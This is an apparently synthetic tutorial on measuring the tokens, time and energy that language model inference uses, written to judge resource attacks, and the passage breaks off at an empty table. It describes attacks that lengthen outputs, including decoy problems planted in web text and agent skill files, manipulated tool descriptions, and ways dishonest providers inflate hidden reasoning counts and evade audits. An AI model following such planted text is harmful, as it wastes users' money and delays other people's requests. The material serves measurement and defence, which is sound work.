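# Measuring the energy, latency and token cost of language model inference to judge resource attacks

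## How a language model request uses time, tokens and energy

A large language model answers a request by writing one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. Each token takes time on a graphics processor (GPU) and uses electricity, and many providers charge for it. In a resource attack, the attacker supplies text that makes the model write far more than the task needs, or makes the hardware work harder on the same task. The answer may still be correct. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) uses the term energy-latency attack for an attempt to make a model's service less available by raising its energy use, its response time or both. Judging whether a particular attack does real damage requires measurement, and interpreting the measurements requires knowing what happens to a request between its arrival and its last token.

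### From the queue to the last token

A request starts in a queue. The serving software, which hands work to the GPU, admits the request when there is room. The wait is negligible on an idle machine but can be the longest part of the request on an overloaded one.

The next stage is prefill, in which the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and, as *CoRun* (2026) explains, produces the first output token. In the decode stage that follows, the model computes one more token at each step and adds it to the text so far. It stops when it produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer, or when it reaches the output limit, the maximum number of tokens configured for one request. The length of the prompt does not determine the number of decode steps. A ten-word question can lead to a ten-word answer or a ten-page one, and most resource attacks on language models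 exploit this by making the answer longer.

Output limits are often loose. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. The limit also caps how much an attack can lengthen the output. If a sentence normally takes 30 tokens to translate and the limit is 600, no attack can lengthen the output more than twentyfold, and a result at that maximum reflects the configured limit as much as the strength of the attack.

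### Why reading is fast and writing is slow

*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for both phases of a 32-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. Prefill of a 64-token prompt took 46 milliseconds, roughly as long as generating one output token, which took about 45 milliseconds on average. Prefill of a 4,096-token prompt took 1.24 seconds, about as long as generating 27 tokens.

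The reason is how the GPU uses its memory. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in GPU memory, apart from the circuits that do the arithmetic. At two bytes each, 32 billion parameters fill 64 gigabytes. During prefill, the GPU applies each parameter it fetches to every token of the prompt, so the circuits do many operations per byte fetched. During decode, it has to fetch the same 64 gigabytes to produce a single token for each request, so the circuits spend much of their time waiting for data. In the feed-forward layers of a smaller model, Wang, Xiao and colleagues found about 95 arithmetic operations per byte fetched in prefill and about 8 in decode.

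Computation therefore usually limits prefill and memory traffic usually limits decode, but both have exceptions. *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026), which used the newer H100 GPU, reports that memory traffic also limits prefill when the prompt is very short, and that computation starts to limit decode when the GPU handles many requests at once. The first exception is probably why 64 tokens took no longer to read than one took to write.

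An attacker gains much more from a thousand extra output tokens than from a thousand extra input tokens. This is also true of electricity use, since Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that decode, the stage that generates output tokens, used nearly all the energy in their tests.

### The KV cache

To choose the next token, the model uses attention, which compares the current position with every earlier token. The GPU stores the data for those earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing it at every step. The cache holds two lists of numbers for each token, the keys and the values, and grows by the same amount with every token the model reads or writes.

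The amount is easy to work out. The 32-billion-parameter model in the A100 tests has 64 layers, and each layer stores keys and values in 8 groups of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes,

or about a quarter of a megabyte. A request that has reached 10,000 tokens therefore holds 2.6 gigabytes. The model itself fills 64 of the card's 80 gigabytes, which leaves space for roughly 60,000 tokens, and all the requests on that GPU have to share it.

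*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two options for serving software when cache memory runs out. The software can stop admitting new requests until memory is free, or it can interrupt a running request and later reload or recompute its cache. Both options delay someone's request. A long output therefore takes time and also occupies memory that other people's requests may need.

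### Static and continuous batching

The GPU has to fetch the parameters for each decode step anyway, so it makes sense to advance several requests with one fetch. The requests that a GPU processes together are called a batch.

Suppose a GPU can process two requests at a time and three arrive together. Request A needs 50 output tokens, request B needs 100 and request C needs 1,000. The server starts with A and C. Under static batching, it accepts no new requests until the whole batch is finished, so A's slot is empty from step 51 to step 1,000 and B can start only after that. Under continuous batching, the server can change the batch after every step, so B takes A's slot immediately after step 50 while C continues.

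| Request | Output tokens | Last step under static batching | Last step under continuous batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 1,100 | 150 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If each step takes 20 milliseconds and we ignore prefill, the person who sent B waits 3 seconds with continuous batching instead of 22 with static batching. If C is an attacker's request, most of the delay falls on B under static batching but stays with C under continuous batching.

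Continuous batching dates from Orca, a 2022 serving system, and according to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) all modern serving systems now use it. An experiment that uses static batching, or sends requests one at a time, is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would affect other users of a commercial service. With continuous batching, users still share the KV cache and memory traffic, and some servers also split long prompts into pieces and process the pieces in the same step as other users' decode tokens. So the time one request takes depends on what other requests the server is handling.

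### Watts, joules and watt-hours

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in joules. One watt is one joule per second, so a GPU that draws 300 watts for 10 seconds uses 3,000 joules. Electricity bills and many papers measure energy in watt-hours instead. One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules.

A GPU uses energy even when it is mostly waiting. Delavande and colleagues, for example, report an average of 0.12 watt-hours (432 joules) per request for a model with 8 billion parameters when an H100 handled requests one after another. They also report that an idle H100 draws about 120 watts, so it would use the same amount of energy in about 3.6 seconds.

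### How these attacks differ from flooding

The familiar way to disable a server is to flood it with requests or connections until its network capacity runs out. Operators respond by limiting the number and size of requests each client may send. An energy-latency attack can stay within those limits because it relies on the amount of work each request causes. Gu and colleagues compare it to older attacks on ordinary software in which a short, valid input triggers a program's slowest case, such as a search pattern that takes exponentially long to match.

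In practice, an attack can depend on both the resources each request uses and the number of requests. An attacker trying to fill a server's KV cache will usually need several long requests at the same time, and Wang, Fan and colleagues assume an attacker who can spread them over multiple accounts.

### From sponge examples to agents

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) popularized the idea of attacking a neural network by increasing the energy and time it uses. The paper describes a search for inputs that do this with no more characters than ordinary inputs. Unusual strings of letters break into more tokens than common words do, and some inputs also made translation models write much longer outputs.

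The team measured the energy use of a GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU, through NVML, NVIDIA's management library, and that of an Intel Xeon processor through the chip's own counters. For specialised AI chips, it wrote a simulator that counted operations and assigned 1,950 picojoules to fetching a number from memory and 3.7 to multiplying it. This ratio of about 500 to 1 is another sign of how much memory traffic matters. In the main tests on translation models, GPU energy use rose by a factor of up to about 30, and time rose by somewhat less.

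The best-known result came from Microsoft's Azure translation service, where 50 characters of text raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. The ratio is so large partly because the baseline was only 1 millisecond, and the researchers suspected that Azure was caching answers. They had no access to Azure's power readings, so their suggestion that energy also rose by a factor in the thousands is a guess from their laboratory results. Image classifiers proved much less vulnerable than language models. Gu and colleagues cite a later study of image classifiers that found energy increases of at most about 3 percent and could not reproduce the original figures.

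Later work on text focused on output length. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace this work from TranSlowDown (2021) and NMTSloth (2022) to attacks such as Engorgio (2024). The first two made tiny changes to the input of translation systems to delay the end-of-sequence token, and the later attacks do the same to general language models. Attackers can also lengthen the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. OverThink (2025) plants decoy problems in public content that an application reads, and the model uses tokens on them while still answering the user's question correctly.

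The newest targets are agents, programs in which a model calls software tools and uses each result to choose the next call. An attack on an agent can increase the number of calls as well as the length of each answer. Gu and colleagues describe one such attack, Beyond Max Tokens, which manipulates agents through the written descriptions of their tools. Limiting the output of a single request does not stop this attack, because the agent can make another request.

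### Who can lose

The same extra work can hurt quite different people:

- The account holder pays for the tokens. Attackers who send costly prompts from their own accounts run up their own bills, so the loss reaches somebody else only if the harmful text gets into that person's requests. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, name polluted documents and code repositories as one route and untrustworthy third-party services that relay requests as another.
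- The operator pays for hardware and electricity. Where access is free or costs a flat fee, the operator has no extra revenue to set against the extra work.
- Other users share the server with the attacker and may wait longer or get no answer at all.
- The owner of a phone or another battery-powered device that runs a model locally loses charge, and perhaps the use of the device.

Miao and colleagues add people who stand near a robot or a self-driving car whose model responds too late.

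### Why tokens, seconds and joules come apart

It would be convenient if one number could stand for all these losses. Shumailov and colleagues start from a formula that shows why it cannot:

energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time

A chip draws static power whenever it is on, plus dynamic power that depends on how busy its circuits are. An attack can make the work take longer, make the chip busier for the same length of time, or do some of both. Energy and time should rise together only in the first case.

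The paper's tables show that sponge inputs can raise energy and time by different factors. In a test where a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and so writes no text, sponge inputs of 50 characters raised GPU energy by a factor of 2.06 but time by only 1.27. This is probably because a short input leaves much of a GPU unused, so extra tokens put more circuits to work without adding much delay. In a translation test, time rose slightly more than energy on the GPU (43-fold compared with 41-fold), but energy rose more than time on the Xeon processor (34-fold compared with 26-fold).

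Token counts are a third measure. Gu and colleagues report that DrainCode, an attack on programming assistants that look up existing code, made outputs 3 to 10 times as long, raised latency by 85 percent and raised energy use by 49 percent. Which figure matters depends on who is affected. A customer who pays by the token could be charged several times the normal amount for output, while the operator's electricity use for the same requests rises by about half.

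## Stating the claimed harm and choosing the baseline

The same attack can cost a customer and an operator very different amounts, so "this attack is costly" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies who loses, what they lose, on which deployment, and how large the loss must be to count as harm. The test also needs a baseline, which is the same measurement taken on ordinary requests, and the choice of baseline alone can change the result tenfold.

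### Turning "costly" into a testable claim

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in a document makes a company's AI assistant write very long answers. The finding could lead to two quite different claims.

| | Claim about the account holder | Claim about other users |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The company that pays for the assistant | People whose requests share the server |
| Resource | Money spent on output tokens | Waiting time |
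| Deployment | The company's current model, price and output limit | The operator's current GPUs, serving software and traffic, with 5 percent of requests carrying the hidden text |
| Threshold | At least $0.50 more per task than with the clean document | P99 latency (the time within which 99 percent of requests finish) at least 2 seconds longer than without the attack |

Claims about the company's costs and about delays to other users need separate evidence. The company's bill does not show whether anyone else waited longer, and a busy server can delay other users even if the company pays a flat fee.

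The tester should set the threshold for harm before measuring, because almost any attack on output length will produce some increase. Gu and colleagues point out that a fivefold slowdown is harmless if the answer still meets its deadline.

The description of the deployment should include the attacker's access to the model, because a claim about an attacker who has the model's parameters may be false for one who does not. Engorgio uses the target model's parameters to search for its prompts, and *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) cites increases of 2 to 13 times in output length for it. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of Engorgio on ten models, sending them only queries. Average outputs were between 282 and 731 tokens, compared with 1,158 for ordinary factual questions.

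A heavy load can come from ordinary use, so it does not prove an attack. Zhang and colleagues describe how, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, ordinary demand and long reasoning together used up the available computing capacity and disrupted the service. Only a comparison with benign requests can separate an attack's effect from the model's normal resource use.

### The amplification factor

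Gu and colleagues express that comparison as an amplification factor:

amplification factor = M(attack input) ÷ median of M(matched benign inputs)

Here M is the metric in the claim, such as output tokens, seconds or joules. The median is the middle value of the benign set, and a few extreme requests hardly affect it. If five ordinary requests produce 300, 350, 400, 450 and 3,000 tokens, the median is 400, but the one long answer raises the mean to 900. The factor for an attack output of 4,000 tokens is then 10 using the median but only 4.4 using the mean.

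Many attacks add something to an ordinary request. The obvious baseline is then the same request without the addition, and its value replaces the median in the formula. In Chatter Attack, for example, Miao and colleagues ran existing test questions with and without a 20-token prefix.

If the attack has no clean version, the tester has to assemble a benign set that matches it in several respects:

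- The model must be the same. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, short factual questions from a set called SimpleQA produced an average of 48 output tokens from one model, Kimi-K2, and 4,464 from another, Nemotron-3.
- The decoding settings must be the same. They include the output limit and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Feiglin and colleagues warn that output length can vary substantially with temperature and that models have different defaults.
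- Batch size matters mainly for time and energy. Requests in a batch share the work of fetching the parameters, so an attack request measured alone would look expensive beside a benign request measured in a full batch.
- Hardware has to match because seconds and joules from one GPU do not carry over to another.
- Concurrency is the number of requests the server has to deal with at the same time. If it exceeds the batch size, some requests wait in the queue, and a test that ignores this may attribute the wait to the attack.
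- Task category and benign length come last. A proof normally takes more tokens than the name of a capital city, so the comparison should be between requests of the same kind and of similar normal length.

The measured increase in output can depend heavily on the task. Miao and colleagues tested Chatter Attack on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the attack raised the model's average output from 424 tokens to 13,346, a factor of 31.5. On the harder problems of MATH-500, it raised the average from 1,271 tokens to 9,578, a factor of 7.5. Dividing the attacked GSM8K output by the MATH-500 baseline would give a factor of 10.5, which is not the increase on either test.

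### Three rules for the comparison

Gu and colleagues rule out matching benign requests to attack requests on any quantity that the attack changed, including output length and latency. If an attack request produced about 4,000 tokens and the tester compared it with benign requests that also produced about 4,000, the factor would be close to 1 however strong the attack was, because the baseline would already include the increase the attack caused. The tester can instead match on the output length of the clean request, or define the benign group before seeing the attack results.

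For their baseline, Feiglin and colleagues gave all nine models the same 100 benign prompts from OASST2, a public collection of conversations with assistants. This avoids the circularity, but it does not match the attacks by task. The attack prompts are open requests for very long outputs, such as enormous lists or the full text of a book. The comparison therefore shows how far such requests exceed everyday chat, but it cannot show that a model wrote more than the request called for.

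The next rule concerns repeated measurements. If a tester times 10 attack prompts 100 times each, the result is 1,000 timings but still only 10 attacks. The repeats show how much the measurement fluctuates. They say little about how an eleventh prompt would behave. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for language model tests, treating repeated samples of one question as independent makes the standard error too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for measurements that come in groups:

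SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the standard error assuming all n measurements are independent, and s̄ is their mean. The sum covers every ordered pair of different measurements in the same group, which here means timings of the same prompt. If the 100 timings of each prompt are identical, the corrected error is ten times SE₀, which is the error for 10 observations. For an experiment on a shared server, Gu and colleagues count a complete run of the workload as one observation because the requests within a run affect each other.

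Different prompts can also be near-copies. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that make reasoning models produce long reasoning. In early experiments, it wrote almost the same puzzle repeatedly. Rewarding variety during training reduced the repetition. Testing 150 near-copies of one puzzle would have revealed little more than testing one.

The last rule concerns how to describe the spread of results. When every attack's output length is divided by the same benign median, the spread of the ratios reflects only the variation among attack outputs. Suppose three attacks produce 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the benign median is 400. The ratios are 5, 10 and 15, but they don't establish that the attack lengthens outputs by a factor of 5 to 15. If the clean versions of the three requests produced 100, 400 and 3,000 tokens, the paired ratios are 20, 10 and 2,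 so the attack with the longest output had the smallest proportional effect. Gu and colleagues use the term "paired ratios" only for results in which each attack has its own benign counterpart.

### One output, three factors

A tester who follows these rules still has to decide what the baseline should represent. Suppose an attack makes a model write 4,000 tokens, and each token takes 20 milliseconds. The average answer on this service has 200 tokens, while a benign question of the same kind and difficulty needs 1,600. The longest answer in the benign test set has 3,200.

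| Baseline | Benign output tokens | Factor | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short average answer | 200 | 20 | 3,800 | 76 seconds |
| Matched hard question | 1,600 | 2.5 | 2,400 | 48 seconds |
| Benign worst case | 3,200 | 1.25 | 800 | 16 seconds |

All three factors are correct, but they support different claims. The factor of 20 compares the attack with typical traffic, so an operator can use it to estimate how many average requests one attack request displaces. But it overstates the attack's contribution because it includes the resources a difficult question normally uses. The factor of 2.5 is the best estimate of that contribution. The factor of 1.25 suggests that a server able to handle its longest legitimate requests could probably also handle a single attack request, but it doesn't show whether the server could handle a hundred at once.

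An attack with a low factor against hard questions can still do harm, but an attacker could do nearly as much by sending ordinary hard questions.

The same problem arises outside language models. Gu and colleagues describe tests of DeepSloth, an attack on image classifiers that normally finish easy images on a local device and send only the rest to the cloud. The attack raised latency to about 11 milliseconds on each of two datasets. This was 22 times the benign latency on the first dataset and 1.5 times on the second, because the classifier normally finished far more of the first dataset's images locally.

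### When the output limit determines the factor

If an attack always reaches the output limit, its factor for output tokens is

output limit ÷ benign output length.

If the model kept writing, doubling the output limit would double the factor even though the attack had not improved. Two attacks that both reach the limit get the same factor, even if one output would have ended just past it and the other would never have ended. Zhang and colleagues distinguish answers that stay on the task but run too long from those in which the model fails to finish, for example because it keeps repeating itself. When a model is stuck in a loop, only the limit or some other cutoff determines the output's length.

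Liu and colleagues came close to this situation with Nemotron-3. One version of their attack produced 32,530 tokens on average, and the limit was 32,768. That is 7.3 times the SimpleQA baseline of 4,464 tokens, and the limit meant that no attack could have scored noticeably higher. They also report that repeated runs of the same prompt varied by only about 1 percent. They take this as a sign that the prompts work reliably, and they may be right, but outputs this close to the limit have little room to vary anyway.

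A report of a factor near its maximum should therefore also give the limit and the share of outputs that reached it. Feiglin and colleagues report the share of outputs above 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, with 5,000 as the limit. The factor alone can also mislead because models differ in how much they write for benign prompts. In their results, GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens on everyday prompts and Claude Sonnet averaged 310, so an output that fills the limit is 2.6 times the benign average for GPT-5 and 16 times for Claude Sonnet. GPT-5's smaller factor reflects its longer benign outputs and doesn't show that it resists the attack better.

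Reaching the limit can also change who is harmed and how. In the Chatter Attack tests on MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 92.5 to 16.4 percent. Miao and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to outputs that used up their token budget before giving a valid final answer. In those cases the user loses the answer as well as time, so a claim of delay alone understates the harm.

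### Two ratios in ReasoningBomb

*ReasoningBomb* reports two headline ratios that are easy to confuse. The attack produced about 287 times as many tokens as the attacker's prompt contained, but only 6 to 7 times as many as benign questions produced. Only the second is an amplification factor in the sense used here.

Liu and colleagues trained three versions of their puzzle writer, with prompt limits of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. They generated 150 puzzles with each version, ran each puzzle three times on the models they tested, and used a tenth of the puzzles on the three commercial models. The ratio of 287 comes from the 128-token version, whose prompts averaged about 60 tokens and produced 17,096. (Calculating the ratio separately for each model and then averaging gives 302, with a range from 39 to 640.)

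Liu and colleagues borrow this ratio from network security. In a DNS amplification attack, the attacker sends small requests to a server that directs much larger replies at the victim. The size of the request matters there because the attacker has to pay for bandwidth. But Liu and colleagues note that users of AI services are limited mainly by the number of requests or by their subscription. Under such a plan, a 60-token prompt costs the attacker about as much as a 180-token one, so the attacker's spending has to be calculated separately from the ratio.

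The ratio of output to prompt length can fall even when an attack produces more output. The 256-token version produced more output than the 128-token version, averaging 18,759 tokens, but its ratio was only 104 because its prompts were longer. Benign questions can also have high ratios. SimpleQA questions averaged 32 tokens and produced 1,158, a ratio of 36. The ratio of 287 does show, however, that a filter on prompt length would not stop these requests.

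The comparison depends on which questions count as benign. This table uses the 256-token version, whose output averages 18,759 tokens.

| Compared with | Average output tokens | Factor | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 1,158 | 16.2 | 17,601 |
| SimpleBench, harder reasoning questions | 4,267 | 4.4 | 14,492 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 11,926 | 1.6 | 6,833 |
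| Puzzles from the same puzzle writer before training | 12,201 | 1.5 | 6,558 |

The published factor of 6 to 7 matches a baseline of about 2,710 tokens, the average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench. That average gives the two sets equal weight, although the first had 100 questions and the second only 10. If every question counted equally, the baseline would be about 1,440 tokens and the factor about 13. The SimpleBench figure is also unreliable because Liu and colleagues used a tenth of each set of 10 or more questions on the commercial models, which would leave a single SimpleBench question.

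The last two rows are more informative about the attack itself. Competition problems, which anyone can copy from a public website, produced almost two thirds as many tokens as the trained attack. The untrained puzzle writer did about as well, and did better with its own reasoning mode off (13,904 tokens). Most of the increase over everyday questions therefore comes from asking for hard puzzles, and training adds roughly 35 to 55 percent more tokens.

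### Reporting ratios with absolute increases

A ratio alone doesn't show how many tokens or seconds an attack adds, because that also depends on the baseline. On the GSM8K mathematics questions, Chatter Attack raised the output of gpt-oss-20b from 253 tokens to 1,980, a factor of 7.8 and an increase of about 1,730 tokens. On MathQA, another set of mathematics questions, it raised the output of the larger QwQ-32b from 3,956 tokens to 6,915, a factor of only 1.75 but an increase of about 2,960 tokens. The time per request rose by about 10 seconds in the first case and 17 in the second. Ranking the two cases by factor would therefore put them in the wrong order for anyone who cares about the extra time or tokens.

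Researchers in parallel computing have made the same mistake. Hoefler (2017) reports that 15 of 39 papers claiming speedups did not specify their baseline performance, and recommends never reporting ratios without absolute values.

Ratios are more misleading when the baseline is very small. If Azure's normal response had taken 10 milliseconds instead of 1, the 6,000-fold slowdown would have been 600-fold, but a person would still have waited about 6 seconds for a translation. For missed deadlines, which should be rare in a well-run system, Gu and colleagues prefer the difference to the ratio. A rise from 0.1 to 2 percent is twentyfold, but it means 19 more late requests in every 1,000.

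When the normal value is zero, the factor is undefined. If an agent usually answers a question without calling any tools but makes 12 calls under attack, the tester should report 12 extra calls. Adding a small number to the denominator would make the factor depend on the number the tester chose, since 0.1 gives a factor of 120 and 0.01 gives 1,200.

Absolute increases do not show how large the increase is compared with normal work. On GSM8K, an attacked request to gpt-oss-20b generates almost eight times as many tokens as an ordinary one, although the increase of 1,730 tokens sounds modest for a modern model. An operator who planned capacity for ordinary requests needs to know both figures.

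## Counting tokens and working out who pays

The cost of extra tokens depends on their kind, what each kind costs, and whose account or hardware is used to generate them. A tester therefore has to count tokens by kind before working out the bill. For models behind a paid interface, the provider supplies the counts and earns more when the total is higher.

### What a usage record contains

Providers usually return a usage record with each response. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, use five counts for each call:

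- Prefill tokens are the input tokens that the model processes from scratch.
- Cache-read tokens are input tokens whose keys and values the provider has kept from an earlier request with the same beginning. The GPU skips prefill for them, and many providers charge less for them.
- Cache-write tokens are tokens that the provider newly stores for later requests to reuse.
- Reasoning tokens are the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer.
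- Output tokens are the ones the provider returns to the customer.

Providers' records group these counts differently, so adding up every number can count some tokens twice. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows an OpenAI response with 2,624 reasoning tokens and a 326-token answer. OpenAI includes reasoning in its output total, so the total is 2,950, and adding the reasoning tokens again would almost double it. Google's documentation gives the price of a response as the sum of output and thinking tokens, so the tester has to add them. Cached input tokens can also be counted twice, because OpenAI includes them in its input total, whereas Anthropic lists them separately.

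A tester who runs the model can count tokens directly. Serving software such as vLLM returns a usage record for each request and keeps running totals for the whole server. The totals are a useful check because they include tokens from requests that the client abandoned. Counting the tokens the model produced is safer than converting its text back into tokens, because different token sequences can produce the same text, as *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

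Even an exact token count can understate the GPU's work. If the server interrupts a request and later recomputes its KV cache, the GPU processes the same tokens twice, but the customer's record lists them once.

### Comparing counts across models, runs and calls

Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same set of murder-mystery questions averaged 1,180 input tokens on OpenAI's o1 and 1,350 on Claude 3.7, 14 percent more, though some of the difference may be text that the provider adds to each prompt. Because tokenizers differ, a comparison of output length between models should also give the number of words or characters, but the bill should be calculated using only the model's own token count.

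Output length also varies between runs of the same prompt, so one run is not enough to estimate a cost. An amplification factor uses the median of the benign outputs, but cost estimates should use the mean, because a bill includes the extreme requests.

Retries are easy to miss when counting tokens. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) allowed their test program up to 16 attempts per request. A program that logs only the successful attempt would omit any tokens from the others. An attack that lengthens outputs can cause retries. Suppose a client gives up after 60 seconds and the model needs 20 milliseconds per token. The client abandons each long answer after about 3,000 tokens, so three attempts use about 9,000 tokens without completing an answer. Whether the customer pays for these tokens depends on the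 provider's terms. Du and colleagues give every retry its own identifier and let the customer's policy define which outcomes are billable.

Tool calls increase input as well as output, because most models keep no memory between calls and the agent has to send the whole conversation again each time. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each of its ten calls adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The total input is 95,000 tokens, although the conversation never exceeds 15,000. If an attack makes each call add 3,000 tokens instead, the total input rises to 185,000. Caching lowers the price of the repeated tokens, but they still count as input.

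The coding-agent tests in *OverThink* show why counting only reasoning tokens can miss most of the tokens an attack adds. Kumar and colleagues hid extra problems in a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Reasoning tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then rose from 225 to 622. Its output rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545, because the agent also wrote extra files to solve the hidden problem.

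### Outputs cut off at the limit

When an output stops at the token limit, its bill is correct for that limit but can't be used to estimate the bill under a higher limit, because the output's length without a limit is unknown.

To estimate the natural length, the tester has to treat a cut-off output as at least as long as the limit. Treating cut-off outputs as complete makes the mean too low, and deleting them usually makes it lower still, because they are the longest. The median remains valid as long as fewer than half of the outputs reach the limit.

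Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* that 131 of 10,000 lengthened outputs reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. They repeated the comparison without those outputs and their clean counterparts, and the conclusion did not change. This check is reassuring because only 1.3 percent of the lengthened outputs were affected. If half had reached the limit, it would have discarded the longest outputs, which matter most.

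If hidden reasoning uses up the whole limit, the customer pays for an empty answer.

### Why hidden reasoning is hard to check

Many providers hide a model's reasoning, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. OpenAI, for instance, returns a short summary of o1's and o3's reasoning but charges for the full text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by ten to one or more, so most of a bill can depend on a count the customer cannot verify. Response time offers a rough check, since writing ten times as many tokens should take much longer, but it also depends on server load.

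CoIn is a proposal for an independent auditor to check the count without reading all the reasoning. It has four steps:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each token and each block. The auditor chooses the embedding model.
2. The provider turns the embeddings into hashes, short codes that change if the data change. It combines the hashes in pairs until one is left and gives that one to the auditor.
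3. If a customer disputes the count, the auditor requests the data for a sample of tokens and checks that they lead to the same final hash.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

The better of two versions detected 94.7 percent of inflated records on average when there were three fake tokens for every real one. When 10 percent of the tokens were fake, the detection rate was about 40 percent. Sun and colleagues argue that providers gain less from such small inflation, but 10 percent of a large company's bill is still a lot of money. The relevance check also misjudged about 12 percent of honest blocks, and the system works only if the provider cooperates.

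CoIn might also wrongly flag an honest provider during a resource attack. In OverThink, the model does generate the extra tokens, but they concern an unrelated problem, so CoIn's relevance check could misclassify them as padding.

A more basic weakness is that the final hash shows only that the provider has not changed its data since committing to them, not that the model generated the text. Hoque and colleagues exploited this by copying a model's genuine reasoning several times and submitting the copies as additional reasoning. CoIn accepted an average inflation of 1,469 percent, which would turn a $100 charge for reasoning into $1,569. Rejecting identical blocks still let inflation of 687 percent through, because a few added tokens made each copy look new.

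Hoque and colleagues also defeated two other kinds of audit. *Predictive Auditing* estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer, using a model trained on data from the provider. A dishonest provider could plant a trigger phrase in that data and raise the estimate by an average of 247 percent whenever the phrase appeared in an answer. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) applies to text the customer can see. It adds up evidence over many responses and caught several forms of misreporting within about 70 responses, with at most a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest provider. Hoque and colleagues avoided detection by adding 10,000 tokens to every tenth count and subtracting 41 from each of the others. This inflated the total by 51 percent over 1,000 responses.

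The newest proposal is TokenProv, by Du and colleagues. The customer's application, any intermediary and the provider sign a record as they pass a call along, and an auditor matches each accepted call to exactly one receipt. This exposes an intermediary that bills one call twice and leaves out another. To connect the count to the computation, the provider needs either protected hardware that certifies which program ran or a cryptographic proof. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 manipulated queries in its tests. With signed receipts, it ran at 94 to 107 percent of the speed of an ordinary system, but a signature alone shows only who issued a count, not whether it is right. Like CoIn, TokenProv requires the provider to take part.

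To measure an attack's effect on the bill, a tester needs the token count that the provider reports, even if it is inaccurate, because that count determines the charge. Measuring the GPU's work requires the true count. When the reasoning is hidden, the tester has to trust the provider's count or use a model whose reasoning is visible.

### Providers that lengthen the answer

A provider can also count tokens correctly and still overcharge, by secretly making the model write more. Chen and colleagues tested five ways of doing this, such as adding an instruction to the customer's prompt. All five raised average output more than tenfold on each of four models, while accuracy fell by an average of less than 2 percentage points.

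Chen and colleagues' audit relies on the fact that a second push towards longer answers has much less effect than the first. The auditor asks each question twice, once normally and once with a request for a longer answer. If the request adds unusually few tokens, the provider may already be lengthening the output. The audit flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. They stress that this does not prove manipulation, since they could not see how the services worked.

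If a service already lengthens its answers, the baseline for an attack test is higher. An attack on output length will then probably add less, and the amplification factor will make the model look more resistant than it is. A tester can reduce this risk by using the model developer's own service.

### From token counts to a bill

Lin and colleagues calculate the expected charge as

(input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price.

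The output count has to include reasoning tokens. Tests of GPT-4o on OpenAI's service used 139,025 input tokens, of which 67,705 were cached, and 201,060 output tokens. OpenAI's prices per million tokens were $2.50 for uncached input, $1.25 for cached input and $10 for output. Uncached input therefore came to $0.18, cached input to $0.08 and output to $2.01, for a total of $2.27, which is what OpenAI charged.

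Lin and colleagues ran the same tests through ten gateways, third-party services that resell access to models. Eight charged what their published prices implied, one charged 7.6 percent too much and another 62.8 percent too much. One of the eight calculated its bill correctly but reported 365,097 output tokens for tests that used 201,060 on OpenAI's service. A customer cannot tell from the bill whether the gateway lengthened the answers, used a different model or miscounted.

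Dividing a charge by its token count can also expose errors in published figures. Sun and colleagues mention a benchmark run in which OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. That is about $600 per million tokens, ten times OpenAI's price for output from the earlier o1, so the cost probably has a misplaced decimal point.

Kumar and colleagues attacked GPT-5 by adding a decoy problem to the web text it received with questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions. The table shows how this attack would change the bill at the prices they give for the newer GPT-5.5 Pro, $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens, if that model used as many tokens as GPT-5.

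| | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
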